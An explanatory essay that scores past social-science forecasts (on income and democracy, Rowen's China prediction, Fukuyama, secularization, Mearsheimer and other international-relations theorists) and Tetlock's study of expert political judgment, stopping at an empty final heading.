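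Przeworski and Limongi checked this against data from 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. Incomes are in 1985 dollars, adjusted for differences in purchasing power, and the last column gives the total number of years dictatorships spent at each income level.

| Income per person | Dictatorships becoming democracies, per year | Democracies falling, per year | Years of dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
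| Up to $1,000 | 0.7% | 12.5% | 915 |
| $1,001–2,000 | 2.5% | 5.7% | 727 |
| $2,001–3,000 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 290 |
| $3,001–4,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 186 |
| $4,001–5,000 | 4.9% | 1.9% | 122 |
| $5,001–6,000 | 6.4% | 0.9% | 78 |
| $6,001–7,000 | 6.3% | 0.8% | 32 |
| Over $7,000 | 3.3% | 0% | 30 |

High income clearly protected democracies. No democracy fell in a country with a per capita income above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975. Dictatorships followed a less regular pattern. Singapore, East Germany, Taiwan and Spain all remained dictatorships for years after their per capita incomes passed $5,000. Przeworski and Limongi concluded that no level of income predicts when a dictatorship will fall.

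Boix and Stokes (2003), in *Endogenous Democratization*, replied that the bottom rows contain very little evidence. Only one dictatorship fell in the 30 years observed above $7,000, and a second would have doubled the rate to 6.7%. Rich dictatorships may be scarce because growth had already turned most of them into democracies. Boix and Stokes therefore extended the data back to 1850. Before 1925, an undemocratic country's yearly chance of becoming a democracy rose from under 5% at $1,000 per person to over 20% at $3,500. Between 1950 and 1990 it rose only from about 1% to 6% over a much wider range of incomes. The effect was weaker after the war partly because Moscow kept communist governments in place in fairly rich countries. Leaving out the countries under Soviet control roughly doubled the estimated effect of income on the survival of dictatorships.

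Both studies mostly compare rich countries with poor ones. The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but something in their histories could have affected both wealth and politics. *Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) instead tested whether a country becomes more democratic as it grows richer. In the usual comparison between countries, income had a coefficient of 0.072, so 10% more income went with a rise of about 0.007 on a democracy scale from 0 to 1. When the paper compared each country only with itself, the coefficient dropped to 0.010. The margin of error runs from about −0.06 to 0.08, so this result alone does not quite rule out the original estimate, but several of the paper's other methods gave negative estimates.

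Acemoglu and colleagues found no link between growth and democracy over the twentieth century either, but did find one over the past 500 years. They suggest that some societies set out long ago on paths that led to both wealth and democracy. In a follow-up study, they found no evidence that income protects democracies, which contradicts Przeworski and Limongi's main result.

This conclusion is disputed too. *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that their method was bound to produce insignificant effects, and that a small change to it reveals a strong effect of income. *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures*, by Cervellati, Jung and colleagues, found significant effects that differed between former colonies and other countries. If this is right, a single worldwide forecast of democracy from income will be wrong for many countries even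 though income matters.

The claim that rich democracies survive has also become less secure. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), an American organisation's annual rating of political rights and civil liberties, shows Hungary's score falling from 93 out of 100 in 2005 to 65 in 2025. Freedom House downgraded Hungary from Free to Partly Free in 2018, when its income per person was roughly twice Argentina's in 1975. Some other researchers classify Hungary as an autocracy, so whether a rich democracy fell there depends on how democracy is defined.

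### China by 2015

In 1996 Henry Rowen, an economist at Stanford, used this research to make an unusually precise forecast, that China would become a democracy "around the year 2015". Leaving aside oil exporters, Freedom House rated every country with an income above about $8,000 per person at least Partly Free, and China was growing fast enough to get near that level by 2015.

Rowen revised the forecast twice. *The Growth of Freedoms in China* (Rowen 2001) described the original prediction as a rating of at least Partly Free, a weaker claim than democracy, and moved the date to 2020 after recalculating China's income. A 2007 article, reprinted as *China is Moving Towards Democracy* (2010), returned to 2015 for Partly Free and added that China would be Free by 2025 if its economy and schooling kept improving. In it, Rowen called his original forecast "a good bet". If that means a 70% chance,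 the forecast's Brier penalty is 0.49. He was more cautious in a short version for the Hoover Institution, where he allowed that the regime might crack down again or that "China might just be different".

The economic premises of Rowen's forecast held. By 2015 China's income per person was roughly $9,000 in 1998 prices, well above the $7,500 he had expected by 2020 in his 2001 paper, and adults now average about eight years of schooling, as he projected. But Freedom House has rated China Not Free every year, so a forecast of no change would have been right throughout. It gave China 9 points out of 100 for 2025, with a score below zero for political rights.

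Rowen's forecast failed at the step from income to freedom. He cited Przeworski's finding that democracy becomes "impregnable" in rich countries, but that finding is about how long democracies last, and China was not a democracy. He acknowledged the objection that no strong theory supported the link between income and freedom, but replied that the correlation was strong. His forecast was therefore partly an extrapolation from other countries, especially Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments, unlike China's, depended on American support.

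A defender could say that Rowen was merely early. *The Longest March* (2018) reran his model and found that it predicted democracy in China no earlier than 2030–35. Unlike most defences of failed forecasts, this one gives a new date to test. *The three futures of China* (Los Angeles Times, 2007) argued that the belief that China would liberalise had spread partly because it helped American companies explain why they were doing business with a government that had fired on unarmed civilians in 1989.

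### What Fukuyama claimed

In his essay "The End of History?", Fukuyama suggested that the world might be reaching "the end point of mankind's ideological evolution". He claimed that no alternative to democracy could still be presented as a higher form of society, even if some countries never became successful democracies. He considered nationalism and religious fundamentalism as possible rivals and decided that neither offered a political model with worldwide appeal. He still expected wars and other events to continue, and thought much of the poorer world would remain in conflict for a long time.

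Fukuyama's 1992 book, *The End of History and the Last Man*, gave two reasons to expect democracy to spread. The first, much as in Lipset's theory, was that science makes countries industrialise and educate their people. The second was that people want to be recognised as equals, and dictatorships deny them that recognition. These reasons made the theory easier to test, since they implied that democracy should gain ground in the long run.

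Democracy has lost ground over the past two decades. According to Freedom House, freedom declined in 54 countries and improved in 35 in 2025, the twentieth year in a row in which declines outnumbered improvements. *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, puts the level of democracy for the average person back where it was in 1978. V-Dem counts 92 autocracies, where 74% of the world's people live, and 87 democracies, according to Democracy Without Borders. For the first time in over 50 years, V-Dem does not classify the United States as a liberal democracy.

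Figures weighted by population exaggerate how many countries have changed. Freedom House says 21% of people live in Free countries, down from 46% two decades ago, but the number of Free countries rose from 87 to 88. Most of the drop comes from India, which has over a sixth of the world's population and which Freedom House downgraded to Partly Free in 2020. Of the 87 countries that were Free in 2005, 76 have stayed Free since. But of the 59 that were Partly Free in 2005, 19 have become Not Free and only 9 have become Free. Modernization theorists would have expected more to move up.

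These counts don't directly test the claim about ideals. V-Dem classifies 57 of the 92 autocracies as electoral, meaning their rulers hold multiparty elections but make them unfair. Such rulers still seem to want democratic legitimacy, which fits Fukuyama's view. The decline of democracy in the United States is harder to reconcile with his view, because he had treated established democracies as societies that had already reached the end of history.

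Fukuyama has conceded part of this. In 2017 he told *The Washington Post* that 25 years earlier he had no theory of how democracies can go backward, and that they clearly can. But he has kept the central claim. In 2014 he named China as the most plausible competitor to liberal democracy, but said he would bet without hesitation that in fifty years China would look more like America and Europe politically than the reverse. In 2022 he argued in *The Atlantic* that Russia's failures in Ukraine and China's handling of the pandemic showed the weakness of governments in which one man decides everything. Observers could judge the fifty-year bet in 2064. The claim about ideals is much harder to refute, because a defender can dismiss any successful autocracy as a government that nobody really wants to copy. Critics, on the other hand, have often wrongly treated any war or coup as a refutation. Samuel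 Huntington's rival forecast of a clash of civilizations added to the impression that Fukuyama had predicted peace.

### The forecast that religion would fade

Those who predicted religion's decline were bolder. In 1966 the anthropologist Anthony Wallace wrote that "the evolutionary future of religion is extinction". He expected scientific knowledge to destroy belief in the supernatural worldwide, though probably over several hundred years. In 1968 the sociologist Peter Berger told *The New York Times* that by the twenty-first century believers would probably be found only in small sects, "huddled together to resist a worldwide secular culture".

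Berger argued that people find a religion easiest to believe when everyone around them takes it for granted. In a modern city they meet neighbours with other faiths or none, so belief becomes a choice, and people can doubt their choices. The theory also depended on the assumption that most people who have to choose will give up religion.

By the 1990s Berger thought he had been wrong. In 1999 he wrote that the world was "as furiously religious as it ever was", and pointed to the growth of evangelical Protestantism and Islamic movements. He made exceptions for western Europe and an international class of highly educated people. He still thought that modern life exposes people to many beliefs, but he no longer thought this exposure usually makes them secular.

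The American sociologist Rodney Stark went further the same year in "Secularization, R.I.P.", consigning the theory to "the graveyard of failed theories". He collected failed prophecies going back to the early eighteenth century and argued that medieval Europeans had been much less devout than people suppose. He attributed differences between countries to competition, since a state church with a guaranteed income has little reason to attract worshippers, whereas American churches must recruit them or close. In 2002, however, David Voas and colleagues showed that much of the evidence linking religious variety to higher attendance resulted from how researchers had calculated variety.

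### How the verdict changed after 1999

American church membership began to fall steeply at almost the moment Stark wrote. The table gives some measures of religion before and after.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Americans belonging to a church, synagogue or mosque (Gallup) | 73% in 1937, 70% in 1999 | 47% in 2020 |
| Christians in England and Wales (census) | 72% in 2001 | 46% in 2021 |
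| Direction of change in 49 countries (Inglehart) | 33 became more religious, 1981–2007 | 43 became less religious, 2007–2019 |
| People worldwide with a religion (Pew) | 76.7% in 2010 | 75.8% in 2020 |

Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart had already revived secularization theory in *Sacred and Secular* (2004) with a different mechanism. They argued that religion appeals most to people who grow up facing hunger, disease or violence, and that its appeal weakens when life becomes safe. This could explain why the United States, with its high inequality and limited welfare state, was more religious than other rich countries. They also forecast that rich countries would become less religious while the world as a whole became more so, because poor and religious societies have more children.

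In *Religion's Sudden Decline* (2021), Inglehart reported that the trend had reversed in most of the countries he studied, with India the main exception. The United States had moved away from religion faster than any other country in his data. These results support the forecast for rich countries, but Inglehart now explained them differently, stressing the weakening of traditional rules about sex, divorce and having children. Religions had long enforced these rules, and societies need them less when few children die. Greater security alone would not easily explain why Americans left religion so quickly during and after the financial crisis of 2008.

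A 2025 study by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared religious affiliation worldwide in 2010 and 2020. The number of Christians grew by about 120 million, but their share of the world's population fell from 30.6% to 28.8%, largely because many people raised as Christians had left. The Muslim share rose from 23.8% to 25.6%, mainly because Muslims are younger and have more children. The share with no religion rose by about one percentage point, to 24.2%. Pew had projected in 2015 that this share would shrink by 2050, because people without a religion tend to be older and have fewer children. But enough people left religion in the 2010s to outweigh that disadvantage. The worldwide part of Norris and Inglehart's forecast also did badly over the decade.

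How well secularization theory predicted the future depends on the claim, the place and the date. Berger's forecast of small sects in a secular world failed everywhere, including in western Europe, and later decline can't change that because he gave a deadline. Wallace's forecast can't be tested for centuries. A more modest forecast in 1968, that religion would be weaker in most rich countries fifty years later, would have been right. But someone who checked it in 1999 against American church membership, which had fallen three percentage points in six decades, could reasonably have called it a failure. Stark was right about the prophecies he collected, but wrong to infer from them that the theory was no guide to the next twenty years.

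### A slower decline in America, and a test of the sequence

The American decline has since slowed or paused. In Pew's large surveys, the share of adults who call themselves Christian fell from 78% in 2007 to 71% in 2014 and 62% in 2023–24, but it has stayed between about 60% and 64% since 2019. Some commentators see a religious revival, though Pew found no clear evidence of one among young adults in its 2025 data.

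A pause of this length is only weak evidence against the theory. In the 2023–24 survey, 80% of the oldest Americans were Christian, compared with 46% of those aged 18 to 24. If about 15% of adults die and are replaced by young adults in a decade, and nobody changes religion, the Christian share would fall by about five points. Over five years it would fall by two or three points, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation between surveys.

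Jörg Stolz and colleagues proposed a more detailed forecast in *Nature Communications* in 2025. They argued that religion declines in a fixed order over several generations. People first attend services less often, then regard religion as less important in their lives, and finally stop identifying with a religion. In data from 111 countries and territories, the gaps between younger and older adults mostly fitted this order. In many African countries the gap was mainly in attendance, while in much of Europe it was largest in belonging. Several formerly communist countries did not fit, because religion had revived there after 1989.

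Much of this evidence compares age groups at a single time, so it may only reflect people becoming more religious as they age. But the theory makes a risky prediction for countries at the first stage. If young Africans who now attend less often than their parents still consider religion just as important in thirty years, and so do their children, Stolz and colleagues will have been wrong about Africa.

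## International relations theories since the Cold War

Fukuyama also believed that democracies don't fight one another. Theorists of international relations, who study why states go to war and form alliances, disagree about this. Realists argue that each state must look after its own security because there is no authority above it, and that the risk of war depends mainly on how military power is distributed. Liberals put more weight on democracy, trade and international organisations. Both schools made forecasts as the Cold War ended, and enough time has passed to judge most of them.

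### Gaddis's charge and the replies

In 1992 the historian John Lewis Gaddis argued that none of the main approaches to international relations had foreseen how the Cold War would end. These approaches included searching data on past wars for regularities, reasoning from the distribution of power, and studying long-term change. Gaddis thought that methods intended to be scientific should have given some warning of so large an event. Kitchen (2010), in *Understanding the End of the Cold War*, agrees that academics "almost universally failed to predict it".

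Realists usually answer that a theory of structure doesn't predict single events. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, wrote that structures "shape and shove" states but do not determine what they do. A theorist can therefore say what will happen more easily than when. This is a fair defence of failing to name the year the Cold War would end. But in 1979 Waltz had expected the United States and the Soviet Union to remain the only superpowers for a long time, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

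Ray and Russett (1996), in *The Future as Arbiter of Theoretical Controversies*, replied much as Popper had, arguing that scientific predictions are conditional and that Gaddis was asking for prophecy. The theory that democracies keep peace with each other implied that tensions would ease if the Soviet Union became more democratic, and they did. But the theory could not predict whether that change would happen. Ray and Russett also found a partial exception to Gaddis's charge. In March 1986 the political scientist John Mueller told a conference that Soviet incentives were changing in a way that "could eventually result in the end of the cold war".

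### Mearsheimer on Europe in 1990

John Mearsheimer, a realist at the University of Chicago, thought theorists should put their forecasts on record. In *Back to the Future* (1990), he wrote that predictions of events soon to unfold "provide the best tests of social science theories". He attributed Europe's peace since 1945 to three things: there were only two great powers, they were about equally strong, and both had large nuclear arsenals. If the superpowers left, Germany, France, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps Italy would become independent great powers. The number of pairs that could go to war would then rise sharply:

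pairs = n(n − 1) ÷ 2

Mearsheimer argued that war is more likely when there are more than two great powers. Five powers form ten pairs that could fight, compared with one pair when there are only two. With more powers, two can also gang up on a third, and each finds it harder to guess who will join the other side. In a shorter version of the argument for *The Atlantic*, *Why We Will Soon Miss The Cold War* (1990), he admitted that no studies conclusively showed that such systems are more warlike, and that his case "rests chiefly on deduction".

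| What Mearsheimer expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| NATO, the American-led alliance, dissolves if the Cold War is really over | It grew from 16 members to 32 by 2024 |
| Nuclear weapons most likely spread in Europe, and Germany eventually seeks them | Germany renounced them again in September 1990, and no new European state built any |
| Civil war in Yugoslavia is a "distinct possibility" | War began in 1991 |
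| Hungary and Romania may go to war over Transylvania | They signed a treaty in 1996 and both joined NATO |
| The next 45 years are substantially more violent than the last 45 | True by a wide margin |

Europe's wars since the Cold War fit the last forecast in their death toll but not in how they began. When Mearsheimer wrote, wars in Europe had killed only about 15,000 people since 1945, by his count. The Yugoslav wars then killed at least 130,000, and the war in Ukraine has killed hundreds of thousands. Neither began as a contest among several independent great powers, and Germany, France and Britain showed no sign of preparing to fight each other. Having more pairs of great powers makes war more likely only if those pairs might fight. If the risk of war between France and Germany is close to zero, making them both great powers adds almost nothing to the total risk.

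A defender can say that Mearsheimer's condition was never met, because American troops stayed in Europe. *Back to the Future* supports this defence, since he wrote there that he was exploring one scenario and that a partial end to the Cold War was also quite likely. In *The Atlantic*, however, he wrote that both alliances would dissolve if the Cold War was really over, and NATO's survival counts against that. Real	premises alone did not determine the forecast, since Stephen Van Evera, who shared many of them, forecast a largely peaceful Europe in *Primed for Peace*, published the following winter.

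### The return of other great powers

After the Soviet Union broke up, realists expected other states to balance against the United States by arming themselves or forming alliances. In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993), Waltz named Japan, China, and either Germany or a west European state as the likely new great powers. Christopher Layne made the same argument that year and forecast that several great powers would compete again between 2000 and 2010. According to *Unrest Assured* (2011), the prevailing view throughout the 1990s was that American dominance would not last.

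In 2010 the United States still accounted for about two-fifths of the world's military spending, and Germany and Japan were still its allies. Layne had already written of his and Waltz's forecasts, in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), that "obviously, these predictions were wrong". He gave three reasons: strong states had motives to side with the United States as well as to balance against it, all the likely challengers had serious problems at home, and an already dominant state is harder to balance against than a rising one. He nevertheless kept the theory and suggested that China might yet fulfil the prediction.

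Of Waltz's three candidates, only China has since become a serious rival to the United States, and it did so later than Layne expected. Anyone who extrapolated China's economic growth from 1993 would have foreseen much of this. The theory added the prediction that a rich China would build up its forces instead of accepting American leadership, which was useful when many Americans hoped for the opposite. Waltz's more general claim, that a lost balance "will one day be restored", can't be proved wrong because he gave no date.

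Waltz also conceded that he had expected NATO to dwindle and disappear. He attributed the error to "an underestimation of America's folly" and not to his theory. He added that the forecast had come true in a basic sense, because NATO no longer guaranteed its members against any particular enemy. That argument looks much weaker now that Finland and Sweden have joined, after 2022, for protection against Russia. His warning that enlarging NATO would alienate Russia and push it towards China has proved much more accurate.

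### Two opposite forecasts for Russia and Ukraine

In 1993 the American political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in "The Clash of Civilizations?" that the main conflicts of the future would be between civilizations, such as the Western, Islamic and Orthodox ones. He thought violence between Russians and Ukrainians was unlikely because both are mostly Orthodox Slavs. Mearsheimer reasoned from power and geography and reached the opposite conclusion. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *John Mearsheimer on Ukraine and nuclear weapons, in 1993* (2014) reprints, he wrote that great powers with a long, unprotected common border often become rivals, and that it "would be unusual" if Russia and Ukraine learned to live in harmony.

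Mearsheimer was right about the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. Their war is the largest in Europe since 1945, and it has been fought within one of Huntington's civilizations. In his 1996 book, Huntington suggested that Ukraine might split between its east and west instead of fighting Russia. The separatist fighting of 2014 partly fits that suggestion, although Russia armed and directed much of it.

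In 2000, Bruce Russett, John Oneal and Michaelene Cox tested Huntington's theory on military disputes between states from 1950 to 1992. After allowing for factors such as distance, alliances, relative power, democracy and trade, they found that states from different civilizations were no more likely to clash than states from the same one. Disputes between civilizations also became less common as the Cold War waned. Huntington fairly objected that his forecast was about the world after the Cold War, which their data barely covered. The later record is mixed. The Yugoslav wars, among Catholics, Orthodox Christians and Muslims, fit his theory well, but the deadliest war of the next decade, in Congo, does not.

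Mearsheimer's forecasts about Ukraine had mixed results. *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993) advised letting Ukraine keep the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. He argued correctly that no country would give Ukraine a meaningful security guarantee. But according to the journal's abstract, he also told American policymakers that Ukraine, "come what may, will keep its nuclear weapons". Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give them up and had none within about two years, according to Council for Livable World's *National Journal Story on Ukrainian Nuclear Disarmament Quotes John Isaacs* (2014). We can't judge his advice because we don't know whether a nuclear-armed Ukraine would have deterred Russia or provoked an earlier war.

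He also argued that Ukraine could not defend itself against a nuclear-armed Russia with conventional weapons. Chyba (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, calls the 2022 invasion a failure of deterrence but points out that, more than three years later, Ukraine remained unconquered and no one had used nuclear weapons. Ukraine had a great deal of Western help, so his forecast was only partly wrong.

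After Russia seized Crimea, Mearsheimer (2014), in *Why the Ukraine Crisis Is the West's Fault*, blamed the crisis on the expansion of Western institutions towards Russia's border. His warning that continuing this policy would devastate Ukraine was a successful forecast. But in the same article he rejected the view that President Vladimir Putin had long wanted to restore the Soviet empire and might go after the rest of Ukraine. He thought Russia was too weak to conquer the country easily and compared subduing it to swallowing a porcupine. In a 2015 lecture he said that Putin was too smart to try.

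A theorist can foresee a conflict without foreseeing how far one side will go, so the two halves of this record are compatible, but his defenders usually quote only the first. The explanation that Russia mainly wanted security is also disputed. *Plan Z*, a study of Russia's war aims, compares what Russia would have done for security with what it would have done for other reasons, such as imperial ambition. On each of four questions, the evidence was hard to reconcile with the security explanation.

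In January 2026 Mearsheimer also forecast that Ukraine would collapse on the battlefield "in the near future" or, failing that, that Russia would escalate in a major way (reprinted in *John Mearsheimer asks How Will the Ukraine War End?*, 2026). This is harder to score than his claim about Ukraine's nuclear weapons because it has no deadline or definition of major escalation.

### The democratic peace

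The claim that democracies rarely or never go to war with each other has held up better than most of these forecasts. The political scientist Jack Levy called it "the closest thing we have to an empirical law" in international relations. Russia's invasion of Ukraine did not contradict it, since Russia was by then plainly an autocracy.

Critics say that the claim that democracies do not fight each other survives partly because of how democracy is defined. Waltz pointed out that some American scholars considered Germany a model democracy before 1914 and changed their minds once the First World War began. John Owen proposed that peace holds between states that see each other as liberal democracies. Waltz thought this exposed the problem, because a democracy at war is unlikely to describe its enemy as one. In 1999 India and Pakistan, which both had elected governments, fought for over two months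 in Kashmir. Defenders reply that Pakistan's army largely controlled its security policy. The distinction is reasonable, but researchers need to make it before a war starts. The dispute may return if the United States, which V-Dem no longer classifies as a liberal democracy, comes into conflict with another democracy.

Wars are also so rare that their absence may prove little. If one in a thousand pairs of neighbouring states goes to war each year, 30 pairs of democracies would have a 41% chance of avoiding war for 30 years even if democracy made no difference. For 100 pairs, the chance would be 5%. The evidence for the democratic peace therefore depends on how many pairs could realistically have fought, and many of those pairs were also allied with the United States.

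Another liberal argument, that trade prevents war because both sides would lose by fighting, has a weaker record. Waltz noted that Britain and Germany were each other's second-best customers before they went to war in 1914. Russia supplied over 40% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021, but this trade did not deter it from invading Ukraine in 2022. Trade and peace have gone together within the European Union, but democracy and American protection may also explain the peace.

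### Polls of scholars before two invasions

The Teaching, Research and International Policy project (TRIP) at the College of William & Mary has twice asked scholars about Russia and Ukraine just before an attack. The first time, between 24 and 27 February 2014, 14% of 905 scholars said that Russian forces would intervene in Ukraine. Russian troops controlled the airport at Sevastopol, in Crimea, on 28 February. Good Authority's *Who predicted Russia's military intervention* reports that scholars who belonged to no school of thought did best, closely followed by realists, while liberals did badly and were especially likely to give a firm no. Scholars at the 25 leading institutions also did worse than others. The article warns against reading much into a single event, since anyone who always expects an invasion would have been right this time.

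The second poll, which ran from 16 December 2021 to 31 January 2022, asked whether Russia would, in the next year, use force against Ukraine's military or in parts of Ukraine where it was not already operating. Of the 378 scholars who answered, 56% said yes, 20% said no and 24% said they didn't know (Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues, 2022, *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report*). Their average confidence was about 6 out of 10. If we treat the share saying yes as a probability, the Brier penalty is 0.74 for the first poll and 0.19 for the second, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The comparison is rough because the scholars did not state probabilities.

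The improvement probably came more from news than from theory. By then, Russia had massed about 100,000 troops near the border, and American officials were publicly warning of an attack. Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine* objects that the question did not mention a full-scale invasion, so scholars who expected a small operation could also answer yes. A separate group answered a similar question about China and Taiwan, and 69% correctly said that China would not attack within a year, though assuming no change would have given the same answer.

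### Causes of civil war that don't predict it

Researchers can find real causes of war and still be unable to forecast wars. In 2010 Michael Ward, Brian Greenhill and Kristin Bakke re-examined two leading statistical studies of civil war. Both had found statistically significant factors, such as poverty and rough terrain. Ward and colleagues counted any estimated risk above 50% as a prediction of war. By that standard, one model predicted none of roughly a hundred outbreaks, and the other predicted 3 of 46. Removing some of the significant factors barely changed the models' accuracy.

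A factor can have a statistically significant effect on war and still barely improve forecasts. Suppose mountains double a country's yearly risk of civil war from 1% to 2%. In 6,000 country-years, half of them in mountainous countries, we would expect 30 wars in flat countries and 60 in mountainous ones, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But a forecaster who knows which countries are mountainous should still predict peace in every country, every year. Compared with giving every country the average risk of 1.5%, accounting for mountains improves the Brier score by less than 0.2%. Later forecasting systems have done better by using data on recent violence.

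### Bueno de Mesquita's forecasts

The American political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has claimed much greater success, with about 90% of his forecasts correct. He asks specialists on a country who will try to influence a decision, what each person or group wants, how much power they have and how much they care. A computer model based on game theory then simulates rounds of offers and threats until the parties settle. In 1984 he forecast that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would emerge as Iran's leaders after Ayatollah Khomeini, as they did five years later. The CIA used an early version of the model, and its analyst Stanley Feder also reported accuracy of about 90%. Ray and Russett quote a 1995 email in which Gaddis himself called a simulation of the Cold War based on the model "an important advance".

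The 90% accuracy figure for Bueno de Mesquita's forecasts is hard to evaluate. His company made most of them for paying clients, so outsiders can't check the full list. Many decisions are also easy to predict, and it is unclear how much the game theory adds to the information specialists provide.

| Ministry | Preferred cut | Power × interest |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 20 | 45 |
| Interior | 50 | 30 |
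| Defence | 80 | 30 |

The weighted average of these positions is 46, and the weighted median is 50. Either is a sensible forecast that doesn't require simulating any threats. In 2006, Robert Thomson and colleagues compared several models on about 160 disputed issues in European Union legislation, and a weighted average of this kind did better than most of the game-theoretic models.

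## Tetlock's twenty-year test of expert forecasts

Famous cases like Ehrlich's famine forecast and Friedman's inflation forecast can't show how often experts are right, because people remember these cases for how they turned out. In the mid-1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from experts and scoring them as the outcomes became clear. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and worse than some simple rules. Experts who reasoned from one big idea did worst.

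### The experts and the questions

Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living, including academics, journalists and intelligence analysts, and promised them anonymity. Jason Collins reports in his book review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, that they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. Each question had three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. Tetlock treated each point as a 10% probability, so an expert might give 20% to economic growth below 1.75%, 60% to growth between 1.75% and 3.25%, and 20% to anything higher. Most forecasts were for one, three or five years ahead, and he could check nearly all of them by 2003. Experts answered questions both inside and outside their own field, so he could see whether specialist knowledge helped.

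Accounts of the study differ on how many forecasts it collected. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), give a total of about 28,000, while Marginal Revolution's *Don't trust expert predictions* (2005) gives 82,361. The larger number is about three times the smaller, so it probably includes a separate probability for each question's three outcomes. The number of independent tests is much lower than either total, because many experts answered the same questions.

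### How Tetlock identified hedgehogs and foxes

The experts also filled in a questionnaire about how they think. Among other things, they said whether politics is more like a clock, which is predictable, or a cloud, which isn't, and whether they could usually see how both sides in a conflict might be right. They also read a description of the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many things, and said which they resembled. Tetlock combined the answers into a single scale using factor analysis, which finds questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. Hedgehogs and foxes are the two ends of that scale, and many experts were somewhere in the middle.

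According to Gardner and Tetlock, hedgehogs applied one analytical tool to many subjects, often called events certain or impossible, and were more likely to say "moreover" than "however". Foxes combined several tools and often said "maybe".

Among the many other characteristics Tetlock tested, education, years of experience, access to classified information and left-right ideology made no significant difference to accuracy, and better-known experts did slightly worse. Foxes did better than hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination, and the difference was significant at the 1% level, which makes it less likely to be a chance result of testing many characteristics.

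### What the scores showed

The experts were overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's radio programme, that when they were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. The table gives overall accuracy scores from Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*. Higher is better, and the average expert scores zero.

| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Frequencies from the recent past | −0.045 to −0.025 |
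| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Equal odds for all three outcomes | −0.010 |
| All experts | 0 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| The recent trend in each case continues | 0.025 to 0.035 |
| Autoregressive models | 0.070 |

Autoregressive models predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities. They explained 47% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best foxes and under 7% for the worst hedgehogs. But the simple rule of assuming that each outcome would occur as often as it had in the recent past did not beat the experts, and would have done worse than giving every outcome equal odds.

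On average, experts forecast little better in their own fields than specialists from other fields did. Foxes did forecast better inside their own specialty, but hedgehogs forecast worse. Tetlock found the worst results when hedgehogs with extreme political views made long-range forecasts about their own specialty. Their extra knowledge may have helped them find more arguments for what they already believed, making them more confident without making them more accurate.

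### Why "no better than chimps" is misleading

Tetlock called the rule of giving every outcome equal odds a dart-throwing chimpanzee, and many readers concluded that experts know nothing. Michael Gove, a British politician who campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union in 2016, cited the book as a reason to doubt the experts who opposed leaving. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock called this "a somewhat dangerous misreading".

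An expert who knows a great deal can still score worse than the chimp, which gives every outcome equal odds, if she is overconfident. Suppose she always gives one of three outcomes 90% and the other two 5% each. Her squared error, averaged over the three outcomes, is 0.005 when she is right and 0.57 when she is wrong, while the chimp's is always 0.22. She has to be right about 62% of the time to match the chimp, although someone picking outcomes at random would be right only a third of the time. If she is right 60% of the time, she does worse than the chimp, but she would have beaten it, with an average error of 0.19, by giving her favoured outcome 60% and the others 20% each.

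A group of Berkeley psychology undergraduates also did worse than the chimp, and far worse than the experts. The study therefore does not support the idea that the public should ignore experts and trust its own judgment, but it does suggest that people should discount experts' confidence.

### How the experts defended their failures

Experts whose forecasts failed seldom blamed their theory. Some said they had been almost right. Someone who had predicted that Quebec would leave Canada, for example, could point out that the separatists lost the 1995 referendum by about one percentage point. Others said they were wrong only about the timing, as the Ehrlichs did about famine. Others said the conditions for their forecast had not been met, as Mearsheimer's defenders say about Europe. Some argued they had made "the right mistake", because it is better to exaggerate a danger than to miss it.

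Any of these defences may be correct in a particular case. But Collins notes that the experts excused their own near misses and almost never other people's. When Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for near misses and for errors that experts defended as the right mistakes to make, the hedgehogs still trailed the foxes. Many experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what had happened than they actually had.

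Tetlock measured how far experts changed their minds. He asked them beforehand how confident they were in their view of a situation, and how likely an outcome would be if that view was right or if it was wrong. Suppose an expert is 80% confident in her view, and thinks an event has a 20% chance if she is right and a 60% chance if she is wrong. If the event happens, her confidence should fall to:

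(0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 57%

When events surprised them, foxes changed their confidence by about 59% of the amount their own earlier answers required, and hedgehogs by 19%. In this example, a typical fox would end up about 67% confident and a typical hedgehog about 76%.

Foxes were especially prone to overestimating the chances of detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some experts to judge the chance that Canada would break up, then to judge many detailed scenarios involving elections, referendums and recessions. The probabilities of the scenarios should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 158% for all the experts and 209% for the foxes, apparently because foxes could imagine how almost anything might happen. When the foxes then adjusted their probabilities to add up to 100%, their forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

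### Whether the questions were too hard

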